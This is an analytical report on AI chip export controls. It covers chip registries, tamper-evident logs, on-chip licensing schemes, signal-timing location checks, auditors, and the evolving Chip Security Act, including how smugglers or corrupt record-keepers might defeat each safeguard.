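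The random selection of chips for inspection also needs protection. In the CNAS design, BIS both keeps the list and picks the chips, so an insider could keep certain chips from being selected without altering the registry. To prevent this, BIS could publish the registry's root first and then choose the chips using random numbers it did not control, such as the results of a later public lottery. An outside auditor with access to the list could repeat the draw and confirm that BIS had inspected the right chips.

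### Privacy and exemptions for small holders

Sastry and colleagues raise the privacy objection themselves. Before anyone builds a registry, they want to know what private information it might expose and how corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse it. They also worry about commercial secrets, because cloud companies reveal little about where their large data centers are or how much computing capacity they have, and a central collection of these facts would attract spies and competitors.

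Their main answer is to exempt small holders and ordinary computers. They estimate that in 2022, AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They add that governments already track many economic transactions. For example, an American business that receives more than $10,000 in cash from a customer has to report it to the tax authorities.

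Sastry and colleagues recommend narrow reporting requirements, secure channels and limited access for the data that a registry does collect. They also want legal safeguards, such as judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and an inspector general inside the regulator. The inspector general could investigate a bribed administrator but would first need some sign that a record had changed, which a saved root hash of the log could provide.

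Convergence Analysis expected a chip registry to do little harm to innovation, because registration alone does not restrict what anyone can do with a chip. But it acknowledged that a registry would make it easier to impose restrictions later, such as a limit on how much computing power an organization may own. People who fear government overreach may object to a registry for that reason.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the broader fear by comparing chips with addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. In the United States, the factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that such rules would be unprecedented for factories and large buyers. It is less helpful against the objection that Convergence Analysis expected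 from US allies, because American drug rules do not require two foreign companies to report to Washington when they trade with each other.

Fist and Grunewald were more concerned with the burden on data centers, which would have to remove working chips for inspection. They calculated that a data center already replaces 13 to 100 of every 2,000 chips each year because of failures, and that inspections would add one more.

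The proposal also suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, as long as these remained a small part of the market. But Hsu's order with Lenovo was for 300 boards of eight chips each, so buying the boards one at a time would have exempted all 2,400 chips. A smuggler would need 1,250 such purchases to collect the 10,000 chips that the inspections are designed to detect. Counting each buyer's total holdings would make this harder, though a smuggler could still use many front companies.

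Small exemptions can also weaken rules on AI training. In simulations for *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that a developer could train a large model over the internet on many separate groups of chips, each too small to be covered by the proposed reporting rules.

### What became of the proposals

Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or possibly the low thousands. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), they concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the export controls significantly. Their central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips.

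BIS's November 2026 rule provides a small part of what was proposed in 2023 and 2024. The agency learns where some chips should be from reports on shipments to American-owned data centers, but this is far less than a central registry with random inspections.

Convergence Analysis thought the Biden administration might soon order BIS to create a registry, and that Congress was too gridlocked to pass a law creating one. But an executive order could not have provided more money for BIS, which the report described as severely underfunded. The administration later issued the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, and Congress has since taken up the Chip Security Act, the bill on location verification.

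The idea has also spread to proposals for international agreements. Rahman traces it from Fist and Grunewald to a 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, and considers chip tracking one of the most effective ways to stop developers from training forbidden models on scattered hardware. Baker and colleagues (2025) would combine ownership records with security features built into the chips. Convergence Analysis had doubted that such features would work because it thought they would be hard to build and could probably be bypassed, but CNAS devoted a 2024 report to them.

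## Governable chips and the records they leave

The registries proposed in 2023 and 2024 would not stop a smuggled chip from working normally in China. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed building controls into the chips. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it in collaboration with IAPS. Fist had co-written CNAS's registry proposal the previous autumn.

### A security module on every chip

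Every high-performance AI chip for data centers would contain a security module, a small protected circuit. The module would check that the chip's software and firmware (the low-level code that operates the hardware) are genuine and up to date. It would also check for an operating license, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, if the rules required one. If any check failed, the module would stop the rest of the chip from running.

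Much of this technology already exists. iPhones use similar hardware to keep out unauthorized apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Current AI chips also have some of the necessary parts.

The firmware check usually relies on a signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a chip with Secure Boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed with its private key. A chip with rollback protection also rejects versions numbered below the minimum stored in its secure memory. An attacker with physical access to the chip may still get past the signature check by disturbing the voltage at the right moment.

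A license has to expire because a remote command can't reliably switch off a smuggled chip, whose new owner can keep it off the internet and shield it from outside signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes a dead man's switch made up of thousands of small circuits throughout the chip, each of which stops working unless it has recently received authorization.

CNAS expected leading companies to need 18 months to four years to develop the missing parts, and suggested introducing the controls in stages. Manufacturers could start with a firmware update that adds an early form of license to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident chips, which show permanent traces of interference, would come next, and tamper-proof chips would come last. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with a fine conductive mesh that detects drilling and triggers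 the chip's destruction, for example with a surge of voltage. They think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

Tamper evidence deters owners who fear getting caught, but only if inspectors examine the chips. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, so CNAS also calls for a way to track who owns them. If a registry administrator marked smuggled chips as destroyed, inspectors would not look for them or find their broken seals.

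### One license renewal

Suppose that tamper-evident chip 0417 is in Meranti Cloud's data center in Malaysia, and that a US agency licenses it for three months at a time. Under a combination of these designs, a renewal might work like this:

1. The chip's security module generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. Meranti sends the agency the nonce and an attestation, here a statement of the chip's identity and firmware version, signed with the chip's own private key.
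3. The agency looks up chip 0417 in its registry and decides whether to renew the license.
4. If it agrees, it signs a license that contains the nonce, an expiry date and the oldest acceptable firmware version.
5. Meranti loads the license onto the chip. It could use a memory stick, since the chip does not need an internet connection.
6. The module checks the signature, the nonce and the firmware version, and lets the chip run until the license expires.

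The nonce prevents Meranti from reusing an old license. A shorter license term would cut off smuggled chips sooner, but Meranti would have to repeat the procedure more often.

| Record | Where it sits | Who could change or delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce and current license | The chip's security module | Someone who breaks into the module |
| Signed attestation | Meranti's files and the agency's database | Either can delete its own copy, but nobody can alter it without the chip's key |
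| Holder and address of chip 0417 | The registry | The registry's keeper |
| Decision to renew or refuse | The agency's database | The agency's administrators |
| Copies of the signed license | Meranti's files and the agency's database | Either can delete its own copy, but nobody can alter it without the agency's key |

The seal on the chip protects only the first of these records.

### An intact seal and an edited database

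Suppose smugglers move chip 0417 to Shenzhen, and the next renewal includes a location check based on signal timing. The chip replies correctly, but the reply arrives too late to have come from Malaysia, so the agency's database records a failed check. A bribed administrator deletes the failure, enters a pass and issues the license. An inspector who later found the chip would see an intact seal, because nobody had tampered with the hardware.

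The chip's signature gives limited protection here. If the agency keeps the signed replies, the administrator cannot rewrite one without the chip's private key, but she can delete it. If it keeps only a field that reads "location confirmed", she can change that field to anything. With an append-only log of the signed replies, anyone who had saved a root could detect the deletion.

However, a log cannot make up for tampering with the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. A tamper-evident log protects a report only after it leaves the chip, and until then its protection depends partly on tamper-evident hardware.

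### FlexHEG: several governments hold the keys

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a more ambitious design, based on a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described it in an interim report, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version. In the fuller version, each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can read the data going in and out. The processor could prove that a company had stayed below a limit on AI training without revealing details of its model, and it could block a training run that broke the rules.

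Changing those rules would take a signed firmware update. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure that requires signatures from k of n parties, such as five of seven governments. The processor hashes the new firmware, counts the valid signatures from different authorized signers, and accepts the update when the count reaches five. No government could impose an update alone, and any three could block one. An update could also change who has to approve later updates.

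For an international agreement, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests starting with unanimous approval by a small group of major states. The manufacturer would load the states' public keys into each processor during assembly. Each update would expire after, say, three months, so owners would have to install the next one. If the states could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones.

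Requiring several signatures does not create a public record of what the governments have signed. Under the five-of-seven rule, five governments could secretly approve a second version of the firmware for chips in a rival country, and the other two might never learn of it. If all seven had to sign, each would know about every approved version, but countries outside the group still might not.

Governments would also struggle to prove that they had not signed an update. A signature proves approval, but Petrie and Aarne say that proving no signature exists would probably take evidence from every device that contains the government's private key. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with licenses, when one government wants to show another that a chip is inoperable because nobody has licensed it.

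Their overview does not specify a log of updates or licenses, but a log could provide much of this proof if the chips rejected any license without an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures. An unlogged license would then be useless, much like an unlogged website certificate in Chrome. Other governments could search the log for a chip's serial number to confirm that it had no license. The entries would not need to include customers' names.

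Petrie and Aarne want tamper-evident records inside the device. The guarantee processor would have enough memory for months of logs, plus a secure memory to detect changes to less trusted storage. They also suggest recording when a chip is switched off, so that inspectors can ask the owner to explain the gaps.

FlexHEG would have several parties keep a record outside the device: the table of public keys that a verifier needs to recognize genuine chips. The manufacturer usually supplies this table, but Petrie and Aarne propose that each party overseeing production publish its own, so that others can compare them. If one party left out a chip, the other tables would still list it.

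These tables would not show who owns the chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore also want a registry and random inspections, at least until people can fully trust the enclosures. They would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it harder for an owner to report working chips as broken. A census based partly on chipmakers' records would cover older chips without FlexHEG. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments might press companies to falsify these records.

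### Licenses at RAND and after

Ten days after the CNAS report, the research organization RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), in which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues looked for technical features that could justify exempting some chips from export controls. One was "offline licensing", which Petrie and colleagues treat as roughly equivalent to an operating license. Another was the "fixed set", which would let a chip work with only a limited group of other chips, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into one large training cluster.

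Kulp also helped lead a follow-up, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), based on a workshop in August 2024. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues again include offline licensing, which they suggest governments and AI developers could use to enforce safety standards. They consider governments better placed to oversee safety because commercial incentives influence them less. But they suggest chip designers could use offline licensing too. Nvidia, for example, could enforce its terms of service against customers who link gaming chips together for AI training.

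Depending on the use, the signing key could belong to a government regulator or to Nvidia, and whoever signed the licenses would also hold the records of who had received one. Nvidia would have its own interest in the sales. O'Gara and colleagues want rules on how outsiders may obtain and use information from the chips, partly because governments could use the mechanisms for surveillance. Such rules would have to cover the license records too, since renewals reveal how many chips a customer is running.

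### Back doors and kill switches

The blogger struct (2024) compares the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management, the technical locks that restrict what people can do with music, films and software they have bought. Licensing also gives control of the chips to whoever holds the signing key. A government with the only key could shut down a foreign company's chips by refusing to renew their licenses. Anyone who stole the key could license any number of smuggled chips.

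Some politicians see the ability to disable chips as an advantage. US Representative Bill Foster says in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* that he wants a licensing mechanism to stop smuggled chips from working, though US chip security bills include a ban on kill switches.

CNAS replies that on-chip controls require neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and that they should apply mainly to data-center chips. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, CNAS (2024) points to Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks that blocks illegitimate firmware while protecting customers' privacy. The example addresses the fear of spying better than the fear of control, because Apple still decides which firmware an iPhone accepts.

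FlexHEG's designers would publish the guarantee processor's design and let outsiders compare it with randomly chosen chips. Aarne and Petrie take the risk of a hidden weakness seriously, citing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. If rival blocs could not agree on a processor, each could supply its own, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed. Inspectors would also test about one in every 1,000 finished devices in depth. If a manufacturer had included 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one.

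Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could accept a license from any one of several governments, which would prevent a single government from disabling it. But a smuggler would then need only one friendly government, so this arrangement would work poorly for US export controls. Requiring every government's signature would stop the smuggler but let any one government disable the chip. A majority rule would avoid both extremes but would require more negotiation over disputed chips.

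Another safeguard is a baseline of permitted uses, such as small clusters or approved AI models, that would remain available after a license expired. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. However, nobody could force owners to install corrections, so a loophole in the baseline might stay open for as long as the chips were in use. Dalrymple's original concept went further and would have ruled out abusive updates in advance. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions, and doubt that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit themselves.

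They see less danger in chips that only verify what their owners report, since no authority could disable them by withholding a license. The government or company that received those reports could still delete the inconvenient ones.

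## Verifying location by signal delay or inspection

Ping-based location verification requires much less of a chip than an operating license does. A trusted server only measures how quickly the chip answers a message, and the chip keeps running whatever the result. In a 2024 paper for IAPS, Brass and Aarne argued that existing AI chips could probably do this after a firmware update. They expected a system for catching smuggled chips to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

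GPS would locate a chip far more precisely than signal timing, usually to within 100 meters. But chips inside a data center often cannot receive the satellite signals, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes them. Signal timing is much harder to fake because no message travels faster than light.

### Timing a signed reply

Suppose the registry lists chip 0417 at a Meranti Cloud data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and there is a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, in nearby Singapore. A check has four steps:

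1. The landmark sends the chip a new nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark subtracts the time the chip needs for signing, halves the rest to get the one-way travel time, and converts that into a distance.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the one-way time is T milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometers is:

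D = 200 × T

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds after subtracting signing time, T is 5 milliseconds and the chip is at most 1,000 km from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the round trip would take about 17 milliseconds.

Brass and Aarne give an example using measured internet delays and a landmark in Osaka. A message from a data center in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip that sent it must be within 933 km of Osaka and is very unlikely to be in China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, and both Shanghai and Tokyo are within that distance. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply only gives BIS a reason to investigate.

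Replies are often slow for innocent reasons, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. An unsigned outline that builds on the IAPS paper therefore proposes that each landmark send about 20 pings and keep the fastest result, since congestion can only add time. Under this proposal, a chip would be flagged only after a pattern of suspicious results over several hours or days.

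Brass and Aarne thought several dozen landmarks would be enough for the world. A few could cover Africa or Australia, but East Asia and Eastern Europe would need more because many permitted cities there are close to restricted countries. A later study by CSET put the number between 39 and 500, according to the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*. At Brass and Aarne's rough prices per server, 39 landmarks would cost about $140,000 to $370,000 in the first year, and 500 would cost $1.75 million to $4.75 million.

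### How a smuggler could fake a fast reply

Delaying the reply is easy but only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. A smuggler with chips in Shenzhen needs to make the reply faster. He could put a relay in Johor, but the relay cannot sign the nonce, so it has to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the answer. VPNs and other proxies fail for the same reason.

If the smuggler had extracted the chip's private key, the relay could answer without the chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

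A smuggler could also exploit the allowance for signing time. If the landmark subtracts 2 milliseconds but the chip signs in 1 millisecond, the calculated limit is 100 km too small. Subtracting nothing would avoid this error but make the limits looser.

Brass and Aarne worry more about dark fiber, private cable capacity that avoids the congestion and detours of the ordinary internet. A chip using dark fiber cannot be farther away than the formula above allows, because that formula already assumes a direct path through fiber. But landmarks may use a tighter formula based on normal internet speeds in their region, and a chip on a private line could be farther away than that one allows. They estimate that a line from Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The cities are only about 100 km apart, half a millisecond by fiber, so it would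 be hard to tell them apart by timing anyway.

Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fiber. Landmarks could allow for this by basing their calculations on the speed of light in a vacuum, but Brass and Aarne's early tests suggest that more than half of the checks on properly located chips might then be inconclusive.

### What a landmark operator could change

For anyone to review a check later, the landmark would have to store at least the following items.

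| Item | Can an outsider recheck it later? |
|---|---|
| Chip's identity | Yes, by looking up its public key in the manufacturer's list |
| Nonce and chip's signature | Yes, they prove that the chip's key signed this nonce |
| Date and time | No, they come from the landmark's clock |
| Landmark's identity and address | Its signature proves the identity, but someone has to visit or time signals to it to confirm the address |
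| Delay | No, only the landmark measured it |
| Distance limit | The arithmetic, yes, but the result depends on the delay |

The chip's signature does not cover the delay, which is the only measurement of where the chip was. If a reply from Shenzhen takes 45 milliseconds and the landmark's operator records 10, the chip's signature is still valid. A signature from the landmark would not help, because the operator controls the landmark's key.

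Hackers could do the same without the operator knowing. Brass and Aarne cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a computer's apparent location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give more precise results there, but Chinese agents could reach them more easily.

The best protection would be to require fast replies to two nearby landmarks run by different companies. For Meranti's chips, one could be in Singapore and the other in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A smuggler would then have to corrupt both operators. A second landmark in Taipei would be less useful, because the smuggler could delay replies to Taipei to match the timing expected from a chip in Johor.

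The outline based on the IAPS paper comes close to this. Landmarks sign their distance estimates and share them with one another, and the calculation still works if some of them are compromised. If every landmark kept the estimates it received, a bribed employee at one company could not replace an old result without contradicting the other landmarks' records. But the outline does not specify how long landmarks should keep the estimates or whether anyone else may see them.

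An append-only log would protect the delay measurement only after the operator had recorded it, but it could also help to date the check. If the nonce included the log's latest root, the chip could not have signed it before that root existed. The next root would show that the signature had been logged by then. The landmark's clock would therefore be needed only to measure the delay.

### A registry of where chips belong

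Brass and Aarne suggest combining the timing checks with a centralized chip registry, which might hold each chip's serial number, its buyer, and the site or country where the buyer installed it. The landmarks would then only have to confirm a known location, not locate the chip from scratch. A smuggler would have to buy chips registered within a few hundred kilometers of their real location. Brass and Aarne think this would probably make large-scale spoofing impractical for almost everyone except governments.

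A registry also lets BIS notice missing replies, since it needs a list to know which chips should have answered. Mobile networks similarly check a phone's identity number against a register of stolen phones and refuse to connect any phone listed there. But a stolen phone is of little use without a network, whereas a smuggled AI chip can work offline for years.

A bribed administrator could leave the measurements alone and change the registered address of Meranti's 500 chips from Johor to Hanoi, which is less than 900 km from Shenzhen. The slow replies to Singapore would then look normal for the registered address. A landmark in Hanoi might reveal the false address, but only if its limit were tight enough to rule out Shenzhen.

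Old measurements also need protection from tampering. Brass and Aarne suggest watching for changes in a chip's usual delay. If chip 0417 responded to requests from Singapore in 3 milliseconds every week until June and in 45 milliseconds from July, someone probably moved it, though its data center may instead have changed its internet connection. Anyone who could edit the earlier results could hide the change by making 45 milliseconds look usual.

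Their paper does not discuss how to protect stored results or registry entries. It also leaves open whether chip manufacturers or a government agency such as BIS should verify the locations, and therefore who would be the custodian.

### Timing compared with inspections

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), the CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen that the R Street Institute cites, compares five kinds of location verification: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS and signal timing. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. This counts against the mail-in inspections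 that CNAS suggested in 2023 as a way to save money.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two remaining methods. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario. CSET concludes that ping-based verification with a small number of physical inspections would likely be most effective. Feldgoise considers inspections especially useful for following up on suspicious results.

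He also said ping-based verification has serious limitations. Some export-controlled chips lack the protected area that would hold the signing key, and a chip can lose its connection for innocent reasons. The researchers considered three ways to add the signing function. Software would be the cheapest and least secure. New hardware would be the most secure but could not help with chips already in use, so they recommended firmware as a compromise.

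Feldgoise described the four criteria as tests of methods for locating chips. Unless "secure" also covers how results are stored, a method could meet all four even if a single administrator could edit its results. Repeatability helps only a little, because if someone deletes a failed check, BIS can test the chip again to find its current location, but the new test cannot show where the chip was when it failed.

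### Exporters and auditors as record keepers

BIS may lack the staff to do many checks itself. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found regulators did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up.

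IAPS has since looked for methods that could work within about a year. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), BIS, the exporter or an independent BIS-accredited auditor could carry out any of them. No accreditation system exists yet. On-site inspections are effective but expensive, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections cost less, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. Timing checks are cheap and almost immediate but reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. BIS could start with timing checks and send inspectors if a result looked wrong.

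*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Erich Grunewald and Onni Aarne, describes a system in which importers would have to hire an accredited independent auditor, which could be an accounting company, a testing company or a new specialist firm. BIS would approve the auditor's audit plan and could penalize the auditor for not following it. Auditors would visit data centers at random, count the servers and examine a few of them closely.

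Grunewald and Aarne estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of any randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited large sites more often. That is 420 inspections in six months. The 2023 CNAS plan needed only 229, but it would probably have missed the loss of Meranti's 500 chips. Grunewald and Aarne's approach does better because each visit covers a whole data center instead of one chip.

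The estimate depends on accurate counts, and dummy servers like the ones alleged in the Super Micro case would make those counts wrong. Opening some of the servers reduces this risk. If a tenth of the servers at a large site were dummies, opening 20 at random would give an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. The audits would cost about $2.50 per chip per year.

Hiring an auditor does not by itself create a second custodian. Whoever does a check and keeps the result, whether BIS or an exporter, is its only custodian. Under the auditing proposal, auditing firms would tell BIS when they found evidence of a violation. Grunewald and Aarne also compare the program to an existing one in which BIS receives periodic reports. If those reports contained every finding, both BIS and the auditor would have a copy, and an employee of either who changed a result would create a mismatch. But if BIS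 heard only about violations, the auditor would hold the only record of every successful inspection, and a bribed employee could change a failure to a pass before BIS learned of it.

The auditor's independence is also in question because the importer pays the auditing firm. BIS accreditation gives the firm a reason to be honest, but a firm known for finding problems might lose customers to a more lenient one. BIS could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors at random. It could also require them to log a fingerprint of each signed report before leaving the site.

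A similar role already exists in at least one place. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) describes a security consultant, approved by the Commerce Department, for an AI deployment at a Saudi university. Alvarez & Marsal wants such oversight to become a regular part of AI exports and discloses its interest in the outcome. The paper leaves open how to handle accreditation, conflicts of interest, liability and the risk of a few firms dominating the market. If one firm audited most of the world's exported AI chips, its database would become almost as tempting a target as a central registry.

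### Objections to tracking

Critics disagree with these researchers about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

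Hoefer (2025) makes a different objection in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that one can learn little from a chip's location without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for a firm with ties to China. He is right that timing cannot distinguish these uses, and under the November 2026 rule the difference may determine whether a data center needs a license. Avellar treats checks on customers and on what they do with the chips as separate tasks. Location checks remain useful against the simpler crime of shipping chips to China, to which Hsu and his company pleaded guilty.

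Hoefer also thinks that skilled smugglers would evade the checks while honest companies paid for them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It still considers them a strong deterrent for large data centers, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. AI Frontiers adds that manipulation tends to produce suspiciously wide location ranges, so even an imperfect check can give investigators a lead.

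The security objection is stronger. The protected area of an AI chip keeps a customer's data and models safe from the rest of the server, and the R Street Institute argues that connecting it to a network for location checks would give hackers a way in. Hackers could also attack the landmarks or flood them with traffic to stop the checks. The outline based on the IAPS paper reduces the first risk by having the server's ordinary processor handle the network traffic and pass signed messages to and from the GPU. This gives hackers less to attack, but a flaw in the new firmware could still expose the chip. Flooding the landmarks is less of a concern because most such attacks last only hours and BIS could repeat the checks afterward.

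The R Street Institute also notes that smugglers could choose places where the timing is ambiguous, such as towns near a border. More landmarks would help, as would authenticated satellite signals like those from Europe's Galileo system. If a chip reported to be in Gdansk were actually in Kaliningrad, a visit to the Gdansk data center would probably expose the false report faster.

Foreign buyers may distrust any American chip that reports its location, even if the function is secure. In July 2025 China summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts. A signed reply to a ping does not let anyone access a customer's data or switch off the chip. But buyers cannot easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else unless the manufacturer lets outsiders inspect it.

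The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, responds to fears of government surveillance by saying that companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers from a constant feed of data to the government, but it also leaves the company as the only holder of the results, even though it might lose a large customer by reporting diversion. If the company sent BIS a new root of the results each week, it could keep the data private without being able to rewrite it unnoticed.

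## The Chip Security Act, from the 2025 bills to the 2026 defense bill

The Chip Security Act would require some way to check that advanced AI chips exported from the United States have not been diverted. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The bill's drafters rewrote most of the text between May 2025 and June 2026 but did not change the sentence that permits this record.

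### From two short bills to a defense-bill amendment

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S. 1705, the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, followed a week later with H.R. 3447, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with four Democrats and three other Republicans as cosponsors. The bills are nearly identical, except that Cotton's involves the Secretary of Defense in the studies that Commerce must conduct.

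Both bills gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Companies with an export license would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was not at the place named in the license application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The bills offered the possibility of looser export rules and larger shipments to allies if the checks made smuggling easier to detect.

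In July 2025, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) proposed replacing the whole text. It extended the deadline to one year and widened the acceptable checks to include on-site audits, certifications by American companies, and pings. In a late August draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), Huizenga tried to attach the Act to that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Lawmakers often attach other bills to it because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act was not included that year.

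The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A check now had to enable "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, but no longer had to establish where the chip was. Huizenga kept this standard in his June 2026 proposal for the next defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names.

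The June standard is narrower than the one in the 2025 texts. Suppose Meranti Cloud sells its 500 chips to a broker who moves them to another building in Malaysia. Under the 2025 texts, a license holder who learned of the sale would have had to report it, because the chips had a new user. A check that meets the June standard could miss the sale and raise an alarm only when the chips reached Shenzhen.

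| Text | Deadline for requiring checks | What a check has to establish | Whom Commerce may ask for data for its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1705 and H.R. 3447, May 2025 | 180 days | The chip's location | Holders of an export license or other authorization |
| Draft substitute, July 2025 | One year | The chip's location | Holders of an export license or other authorization |
| Defense-bill draft, August 2025 | One year | The chip's location | Holders of an export license or other authorization |
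| Committee version, March 2026 | One year | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Companies that produce, sell or transfer the chips, even without a license |
| Defense-bill amendment, June 2026 | One year | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |

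MeriTalk reports that the House passed its defense bill on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206. It is unclear whether that bill included Huizenga's amendment. House and Senate leaders later agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the final defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

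*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to approve the three measures. He did so on December 3. Politico called his endorsement significant, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final wording, so the June amendment is the latest public text of the record clause, and the law could differ from it.

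Among the other chip bills from 2025, the GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would have paid whistleblowers for reporting smuggling.

### A record that Commerce may keep

Under the Act, the Secretary "may" maintain a record of the covered chips and include "the location and current end-user of each such product". This would be a chip registry, but the Secretary would not have to create or complete it.

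The June text also lets Commerce choose whether to require reports of failed checks. The committee's version told Commerce to issue a final rule that "includes" a duty to inform BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is not in a destination of concern. In the June text, the rule "may include" that duty. Commerce could therefore comply with the June text without keeping a list of chips or hearing about failed checks. Only the companies that sold the chips, ran them or checked on them would then have records.

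Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be mandatory because it would help Commerce enforce the export controls now and could help verify a treaty later. Rehman has no legal training and calls the post lightly researched, but is correct that the word "may" makes the record optional.

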